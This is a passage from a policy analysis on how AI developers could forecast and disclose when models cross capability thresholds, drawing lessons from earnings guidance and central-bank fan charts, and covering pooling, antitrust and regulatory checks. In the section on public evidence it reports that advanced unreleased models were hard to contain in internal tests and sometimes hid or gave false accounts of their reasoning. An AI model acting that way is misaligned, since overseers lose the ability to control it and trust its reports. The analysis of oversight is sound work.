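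The timing suggests that managers set the ranges low deliberately rather than out of pessimism. When a company gave several ranges for the same quarter, the last was lower relative to the eventual result than the first. Managers know more by then, so honest forecasts should have become more accurate. They also face more pressure to beat expectations as the announcement approaches.

In the 2021 survey, managers largely confirmed this. About 60% said their private expectation was very likely to be in the upper half of their published range or above it, and fewer than 7% put it below the midpoint. One manager described starting with a forecast of $2.90 a share when the internal budget was about $3, raising the forecast a little each quarter, and finally beating a forecast of $2.97.

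Ciconte and colleagues had to infer expectations from results, while Call and colleagues relied on what managers were willing to tell them. Because the two studies agree despite having different weaknesses, the finding is fairly secure for American companies in this period.

Analysts didn't fully correct for the bias. After 2002, their forecasts stayed close to the midpoint of the range even though results were typically near the top. Investors corrected for it better, since share prices moved as if managers expected the upper end. Analysts may have had a reason not to correct for it, because they depend on managers for access.

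### Ranges that miss two times in three

On average, managers in the survey thought earnings had a 78.5% chance of falling inside their first range for the period. Call and colleagues checked these companies' records and found that only 31% of results fell inside that range. The share was 35% for quarterly forecasts and 21% for annual ones.

If results follow a bell curve centered on the middle of the range, a range that contains 31% of them would have to be about three times as wide to contain 78.5%.

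Some of this gap may come from how managers understood the question. Almost a quarter had said their private expectation was very likely to be above the range, so some may have counted a result above the range as a success. Companies also published their ranges without stating a probability, and a company may choose a narrow range because its competitors do. Even so, a gap of 47 percentage points is too large to dismiss as a misunderstanding.

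Managers had good reason to set their ranges accurately. About 70% thought a result below their range would very likely damage the credibility of their later guidance, and 56% expected a significant fall in the share price. Only 10% thought a lawsuit very likely.

### Explaining what is in the forecast

Call and colleagues cite earlier studies in which investors found forecasts of separate items, such as sales and costs, more credible than a forecast of profit alone. In their own survey, managers who gave guidance on more items worried somewhat less that missing a forecast would hurt their credibility, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. Separate items are easier to check, and a company that misses its profit forecast can show which item went wrong. This evidence does not show that itemised forecasts are more accurate.

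Readers also need to know what a forecast leaves out. May's *A Survey of How Public Companies Are Providing Guidance in Light of Tariffs* reviewed the earnings releases of 100 large American companies, mostly from April and May 2025, when new tariffs had made costs hard to predict. The companies dealt with tariffs in five ways, and 20% did not take them into account. An investor who compared one of those companies with a competitor that had included tariffs would have been comparing forecasts based on different assumptions.

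### What companies do when uncertainty rises

A company that becomes less certain should widen its range, but few did when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Of the managers whose companies gave guidance, 44% said they had withdrawn it between March and May 2020, and 6% said they had widened it. Another 16% stayed silent. In April 2020 the SEC's chairman had publicly urged companies to keep giving investors forward-looking information and had promised not to second-guess good-faith attempts.

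Withdrawing a forecast makes sense if the old figures have become misleading, but investors then lose the company's view when they most need it. Most companies returned to their usual practice, and 71% of managers said the pandemic had not changed their guidance policy.

### The Bank of England's fan chart

Central banks can't easily stop forecasting when the economy becomes unpredictable, because they still have to set interest rates and explain their decisions. The Bank of England forecasts inflation up to three years ahead. In 1996 it began publishing the forecast as a fan chart, with shaded bands that spread out from the latest figure. The darkest band covered the central 30% of the probability, and the whole fan covered 90%.

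*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Bank drew the fan by joining halves of two bell curves at the most likely value, which let one side be wider than the other. Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with a spread of 1 percentage point below it and 1.5 points above it. The chance of inflation above 2% is then 1.5 ÷ (1 + 1.5) = 60%. The Bank took the basic width from its past forecast errors, and its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, used its judgement to adjust the shape.

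In 2023, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after inflation had risen far more than the Bank expected. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's forecasts had become significantly less accurate, but that other central banks and outside forecasters had done about as badly. The pandemic and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine had surprised them all.

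Bernanke did find problems inside the Bank. Some of its software was out of date, and its main economic model had serious shortcomings. Staff tended to start from the previous forecast and adjust it slightly, so they could be slow to recognize that the economy had changed.

Bernanke's review recommended that the Bank of England drop its fan charts. He wrote that they had "weak conceptual foundations", attracted little public attention and conveyed little that the Bank could not communicate more directly. He recommended that the Bank instead describe the risks in words, publish its record of past forecast errors and explain the recent ones.

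This wasn't because the probabilities were badly wrong. Aikman and colleagues tested the fan charts against results from 2004 onwards and found them well calibrated for inflation, though less so for economic growth. But three of the seven researchers work at the Bank, and a test on about twenty years of overlapping forecasts could miss moderate errors. The researchers mainly criticised the charts for mixing past errors with the committee's judgement, so readers couldn't tell how much of the width or the tilt came from each.

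### Why Bernanke preferred scenarios

A fan chart shows how likely high inflation is, but it doesn't show what would cause it or what the Bank of England would do about it. Bernanke wanted the Bank to publish a few scenarios alongside its central forecast. One scenario might assume that energy prices are 20% higher than expected, and another that wages respond more strongly to prices. The Bank could then show how it would probably change interest rates in each case. An AI developer's contingency plan would similarly show how the developer would probably respond to different scenarios.

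Scenarios also help to explain mistakes. The Bank's forecasts depend on assumptions about inputs such as energy prices and the path of interest rates. After a miss, staff can rerun the old forecast with the actual figures. Any remaining error must come from the model or from someone's judgement.

But Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, accept that the Bank can consider only a limited number of scenarios at a time and that these can't cover every outcome. They also report that the Bank would keep its fan charts "for now", basing them on past forecast errors and explaining in words whether the risks were greater on one side. Separating the two answers the complaint about mixing them.

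The Bank of England has since changed its forecast format repeatedly. In November 2025 it supplemented its central projection with detailed scenarios that included illustrative interest rate responses (Bank of England, 2025). In January 2026 it began reviewing its forecast errors in a separate *Forecast Evaluation Report* (Bank of England, 2026).

War in the Middle East then made energy prices so uncertain that in April the Bank dropped its central forecast and published three scenarios. Reuters (2026) reported that inflation in the mildest scenario peaked at just over 3.5% at the end of 2026. In his speech *Central reservations*, Taylor, a member of the rate-setting committee, recalled only one recent precedent, in May 2020, when the Bank published a single illustrative scenario.

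The Bank of England resumed publishing a central forecast in July. Scotiabank (2026) reports that it put inflation at 3.2% at the end of 2026 and 2.1% a year later. By November the Bank expected inflation to reach about 5% in the middle of 2027. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month attributes the change to a much further rise in energy prices and a stronger economy than expected. In July the committee had assumed that a weak economy would limit the knock-on effects. Because it had published that assumption, readers could see in November which part of its reasoning had changed.

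### Disagreement and error at the Federal Reserve

The US Federal Reserve reports disagreement among its forecasters separately from the likely size of forecast errors, two kinds of uncertainty that people often confuse. In its 2025 Summary of Economic Projections, up to 19 officials each forecast growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates, and the Fed published the median and full range of their forecasts. In separate charts, it drew a band around the median that would contain about 70% of outcomes if future errors resembled those of the previous 20 years.

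The band is usually much wider than the range of opinions. Suppose the officials' inflation forecasts run from 2.1% to 2.6%, with a median of 2.3%, and past forecasts have typically missed by a percentage point. The band would then run from 1.3% to 3.3%. The officials' forecasts differ from one another far less than past forecasts have differed from actual inflation, partly because the officials use the same data and similar models.

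An AI developer that polled its own staff could make the same mistake. If twelve researchers all expect a model to cross a capability threshold between month 11 and month 14, their agreement doesn't show how far off such forecasts usually are.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Earnings and inflation forecasts get clear results much more often than forecasts of capability thresholds do.

| | Company earnings | UK inflation | Capability threshold |
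|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the result | The company, with a yearly audit | The national statistics office | Usually the developer |
| How often a result arrives | Every quarter | Every month | Perhaps once per threshold |
| Who can change the definition | Accounting bodies, though companies also use adjusted figures | The statistics office | Usually the developer |

Earnings are a less consistent check on forecasts than the table suggests. In the 2021 survey, 40% of companies with guidance forecast an adjusted version of earnings per share, which leaves out items that managers consider unusual, while 26% forecast the standard version. The check may also become less frequent, since the CFA Institute notes that American policymakers are again debating a move from quarterly reports to reports every six months. But investors still get a number on a known date, whereas Anthropic and outside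 experts studied much of the same evidence and disagreed about whether the company's research threshold had been crossed.

The evidence of overconfidence probably carries over best to capability forecasts. Managers know their business well and learn the result within months, yet they usually miss ranges they expect to hit. Developers face harder questions and get less feedback, so they have less chance to learn from their errors. If the 80% range in the running example, 7½ to 20 months, were as overconfident as the managers' ranges, a well-calibrated one would run from under three months to nearly five years. Nobody has shown that developers are that overconfident, and asking them for explicit percentiles may reduce the problem. But a regulator shouldn't assume that inside knowledge produces well-calibrated ranges.

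Officials could also easily repeat the analysts' mistake. An official who receives "9 to 18 months" with no median will probably plan for the middle, even if the developer expects a different date. The downward bias in earnings guidance is less likely to carry over. Managers forecast low because missing a forecast hurts them more than beating it by the same amount helps them, and developers have different reasons to give a date earlier or later than they expect.

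Developers may also withdraw forecasts when progress becomes erratic, as companies did with their financial guidance in 2020. The comparison is closest where disclosure is voluntary. A signatory to the EU Code has to keep its estimate up to date, so its position is more like the Bank of England's. It could switch to scenarios if it no longer trusted a single distribution.

AI developers can only partly adopt the practice of using past errors to set the width of a range. A developer that forecasts task length each quarter would have 20 results after five years, enough for a rough estimate of its typical error. A forecast of when its models will cross a particular threshold might produce only one result in that time. The quarterly errors would help set the range for the part of that forecast that depends on task length, but they would not help determine whether a model becomes dangerous at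 a task length of 64 hours.

A regulator can use Bernanke's way of sorting errors after a single result. Suppose the developer in the running example forecast a crossing in month 12 and it came in month 19. Its computing power for training grew 2.5-fold a year instead of the fivefold it had assumed. Rerunning the old forecast with the actual growth gives month 16, so the slower growth explains four months of the error. The other three had another cause, such as overrating the current model or expecting algorithms to improve too quickly, and the regulator can ask the developer which it was.

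## Secrecy, incentives and checks by the regulator

Company managers mostly have reason to set their earnings forecasts low, but AI developers have reasons to skew their capability forecasts in different directions. A regulator usually can't tell which reason is strongest.

### Reasons to misstate a forecast

A developer can put off expensive safeguards by telling the AI Office that a dangerous capability is three years away, and make its shares look more valuable by telling investors that the same capability is one year away. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both pressures in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public while assuring governments that their models were safe enough. A developer that mainly wants to avoid blame can forecast a range so wide that nobody can call it wrong.

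Staff can bias a forecast without lying, for example by choosing the slower of two plausible trends or by stopping testing a week early. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, as saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. People who believe that a pause would put a worse company in the lead will find it easy to prefer evidence that no pause is needed.

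Companies sometimes report unwelcome results. That same September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest abilities at first. But OpenAI had already built Astra, and the announcement also advertised its power. A company might be less willing to volunteer a forecast date for a model it hasn't built yet.

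A forecast is easiest to skew when the developer reports only a date. If the developer in the running example reports 15 months instead of 12, nobody can object. If it also has to disclose its inputs, it must support the later date by claiming either that each doubling takes five months instead of four or that its best model has a task length of about 4¾ hours instead of 8. Officials can compare the first claim with public trends and the second with test results.

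The regulator can best identify forecast dates that are too early by checking them against the company's spending. A developer that promises investors a new model in spring should already have the computing power to train it. The regulator can ask for the forecast that managers used to set the budget, because errors in that forecast cost the company money.

Percentiles and scoring discourage very wide ranges, but a developer can also gain from a range that is too narrow. If the developer in the example keeps its median but narrows its 80% range from 7½–20 months to about 9.7–16, the forecast chance of crossing the threshold within nine months falls from about 20% to 5%. At 5%, buying the isolated servers in the contingency plan is no longer clearly worthwhile, so the company can save $50 million by not buying them, and its forecast also looks more precise. A regulator can make this harder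 by asking developers to base the width of their ranges on past forecast errors and to justify anything narrower.

### What public evidence misses

Outsiders mostly judge AI progress by the models they can use. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the debates inside the companies. Some said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it.

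The sources are anonymous, and some may want to influence the debate. But unreleased models have also produced public results. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 150 years.

The article gives no test scores, so "far more powerful" could mean three months ahead or a year ahead. Neither company's reply narrows this down. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

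Staff at both companies were also debating whether to stop releasing their best models. If the companies did stop, public tests would become misleading. Suppose the best public model and the best internal model both start at a task length of 8 hours. Over the next year, the public figure stays the same while the internal one doubles every four months. Public tests would show no progress, although internal models would have reached 64 hours.

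Anthropic has shown that a company can disclose such a model without giving away much. In August it revealed that its staff were heavily using "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, for coding and other work. According to Axios, the company said it was "less confident" in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements. A regulator with full access to Model 2 would have had the same problem, so regulators need to see both the scores and how well the tests work.

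### Three audiences for one forecast

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a forecast secret. A list of uncertainty drivers may reveal a new training method or the opening date of a data centre. Thieves could also use a forecast to learn when a dangerous model might exist without finished security. In the running example, the model might exist in month 7, but the security work will not be finished until month 9.

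The effect of a disclosed forecast on rivals is harder to judge. In July 2026, senior staff from several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A company may cut its safety testing to keep up if it learns that its main competitor expects a breakthrough in seven months, or it could relax if the competitor expects one in two years. Nobody has measured either effect. Chief executives already make public predictions about AI, so a rough forecast probably adds little to the pressure, but an exact date with reasons might add more.

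A developer can deal with most of these problems by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The table shows one way to divide the material.

| | Regulator | Vetted reviewers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast dates | All percentiles for each threshold | All percentiles for each threshold | Chance of crossing within a year, rounded |
| Internal models | Test scores and current uses | Raw results and access to the models | Whether a stronger unreleased model exists |
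| Training plans | Schedule and computing power | Whatever they need to rerun the forecast | Nothing |
| Safeguards | Completion dates and any gap in protection | Details of the safeguards they check | What the company plans; gaps only after they close |
| Past forecasts | All of them, with reasons for errors | All of them, with reasons for errors | Forecasts and results, after a delay |

The regulator needs the most detail because it may have to act. Reviewers need enough to repeat the calculation, but they rarely need to know when a product will launch. The public needs less detail, but it should get some because hospitals, banks and local governments also have to prepare for dangerous AI, and outside forecasters can spot mistakes that a small government office misses. Publishing forecasts a year late would remove most of their commercial value while still letting people judge how good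 they were.

The EU's AI Act already gives developers some protection when they share secrets with officials. The law firm Kennedys points to the confidentiality safeguards in Articles 53(7) and 78, and another firm, Crowell & Moring, notes that confidentiality duties bind both the AI Office and national authorities. Under Article 78, authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. When the AI Office collects forecasts, it should state that one purpose is to compare them with results, so that it doesn't have to delete them before making the comparison.

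Separate versions also let a company tell each audience what that audience wants to hear. Anthropic's August report expressed more doubt about the research threshold in its private version than in its public one. To limit this, a regulator could require that the public version give the same overall impression as the confidential one, and could check both against what the company tells investors. A developer might have a good reason to publish "more likely than not within a year" instead of "62%", but not to publish "unlikely".

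### Pooled forecasts and the EU Taskforce

The Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues lets a developer draw on forecasts pooled with other developers to estimate when it will reach the next risk tier. The Signatory Taskforce is the natural place to organise this pooling. The European Commission describes it as a body set up by the companies that signed the Code and chaired by the AI Office. Most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, and members also discuss new technology and research relevant to the Code.

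The Forecasting Research Institute presented on pooled forecasts at the Taskforce's meeting in March 2026. Under the proposal, developers would answer set questions twice a year, and outsiders would see only an anonymised aggregate of the answers. Signatories asked questions. CADE's summary of the fourth meeting, in July, records no decision on forecasts.

The Code lets each developer define its own risk tiers, which makes their forecasts hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds a similar problem in tests for biological risks, because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Set questions would solve the problem for forecasts, because the AI Office could directly compare every company's answer about the same event, such as a model solving half of a fixed set of hacking tasks. Combining the answers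 should also cancel some individual errors. A company may also be franker about expecting an early date if nobody can trace the answer to it.

However, pooling forecasts would hide some of what a regulator most needs to know. Suppose five developers expect to cross a common threshold in 6, 12, 14, 18 and 30 months. The median is 14 months, but the danger begins when the first developer crosses the threshold, which is expected in month 6.

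Averaging probabilities has the same problem. If each of the five has a 20% chance of crossing within nine months, the average is 20%. The chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, if their progress is unrelated. If they all depend on the same advances and would cross together, it is 20%. The true figure is somewhere in between, and the average doesn't show where. The questionnaire should therefore also ask when the first developer anywhere will cross, and the published result should include the earliest few answers or at least the spread.

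Anonymity is difficult because the Code's safety chapter applies to so few companies. For example, five companies might give answers that average 14 months, for a total of 70. If a sixth joins the next round, the others repeat their answers and the average drops to 13, the new total is 78, and everyone can work out that the newcomer answered 8 months. The organisers could reduce this risk by publishing rounded medians instead of averages and by setting a minimum number of answers.

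Full anonymity would also prevent anyone from scoring the forecasters. An independent body could keep the individual answers under code numbers and send each company its own score. That would help honest companies improve, but it wouldn't expose a dishonest one, so the AI Office would still need each developer's own estimate. The AI Office should also discourage companies from copying the group's aggregate forecast into their frameworks, because if every developer reported the last aggregate as its own forecast, the next one would contain almost no new information.

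### Would pooling break competition law?

Competition law generally forbids rivals to coordinate when that would harm customers. If two companies tell each other when they expect their next models, each may feel less need to hurry.

An American lawsuit over an alleged AI slowdown has made companies more alert to this danger. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

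The plaintiffs object to an agreement among rivals. They accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or for an exemption from competition law. Answering a regulator's questionnaire resembles such an agreement much less than the September statements did.

Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration thinks the leading companies want to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and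 Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes other ways to structure safety talks.

Pooled forecasts probably don't need an antitrust exemption. In November, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. These are American opinions about cooperation that goes beyond a questionnaire. European law has its own tests, so the AI Office should get advice from the Commission's competition lawyers before the first round.

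A careful design would remove most of the risk. Companies would send their answers to an independent body and never see each other's. The questions would be about capabilities rather than prices or launch dates, and everyone would receive the aggregate at the same time. Some effect on competition would remain. If five developers each fear that a rival will cross a threshold in six months, and the aggregate forecast is 18 months, all of them may slow down without agreeing to anything. That would be good for safety, but subscribers like the plaintiffs might object.

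### Checking what a developer reports

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories complain that the most demanding duties under Europe's AI rules depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Forecasts are harder to verify because nobody can yet test a claim about next year, but a regulator can check what went into them.

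**Past forecasts.** A developer may cross only one threshold in several years, so the regulator should also collect forecasts that can be checked more often. Before testing each new model, the developer could send the AI Office a dated prediction of its scores. If the predictions are honest and independent of each other, about half the models should score above their predicted median. Eight or more out of ten would score above it by chance only about 5% of the time. That pattern would justify asking for internal documents, but it wouldn't prove bad faith, because forecasters outside the companies have underestimated AI too.

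**Access to internal tests.** Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office has asked experts about "embedded" evaluations. Martino Lena thinks access alone isn't enough, because developers still decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. The article proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For a forecast, the most important choice to record is when the testers stopped trying to raise a model's score.

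Developers may also prepare for a known test. Siméon Campos, who has worked on risk thresholds, warned in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) that companies could "game" the benchmarks that regulators use. The AI Office should keep some test tasks secret and replace them regularly.

**Outside review.** In December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies also promised to publish a timeline for technical safety controls, but their listed commitments don't include a capability forecast. An auditor could compare the timeline with a forecast only if the company agreed to add one.

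A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) recommends that auditors get confidential information and access to key staff. They could then ask a forecaster in private whether the published range matches the internal one. The AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators should be and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Such rules would be more useful if they also covered people who review forecasts, since an expert in testing biological risks may know little about probability.

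The November report by Mills shows that employees will talk when they are worried enough. According to Fortune, Marks said that concern about the risks rises with seniority, so some of the people who know most may be willing to speak. They can use the AI Office's confidential reporting tool instead of going to journalists. But one worried employee doesn't prove that a forecast is dishonest, because in a group of twelve researchers someone will usually expect the capability earlier than the official date. If the developer has to report the full range of staff forecasts, a whistleblower can point to something more specific, such as an early forecast that managers left out.

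Companies will write vaguer forecasts if they can be punished for being wrong. ZURB reports that a lawyer told TechCrunch a specific promise can become a deceptive-marketing claim if the company fails to keep it. A regulator should therefore penalise a developer for hiding a contrary internal forecast, inventing a basis for its forecast or refusing to give percentiles, but not for making an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong.

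Even a large fine can fail to deter misreporting if the regulator rarely detects it. Suppose a developer saves $50 million by misreporting and has a 10% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to outweigh the gain on average. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with yearly sales of $50 billion. That would be enough at a 10% chance of detection, but not if the chance fell below about 3%.

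### The staff a regulator would need

Most of these checks require staff who are hard to hire. Engineers who have tested frontier models can tell a serious elicitation effort from a weak one. Statisticians can spot percentiles that contradict each other and ranges that are suspiciously narrow. Someone who understands data centres and chip orders can check whether a training schedule is realistic, and investigators can compare a forecast with board papers and emails. The office also needs security specialists, because a collection of every developer's plans would be an obvious target for spies.

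Regulators should start hiring before the law requires it. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* warns that assessment skills take time to develop and that only a limited number of people may be able to make the necessary judgements credibly. Many of these people have worked for the companies or would like to, so a regulator would need rules on shareholdings and on how soon staff can move to a company they have reviewed.

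METR's investigation at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, which gives a rough idea of the workload. Repeating it twice a year at six developers would take about 330 person-weeks a year, or seven people working full time. The EU could afford that many staff, but they would cover only one kind of risk, and the Code requires estimates for at least four.
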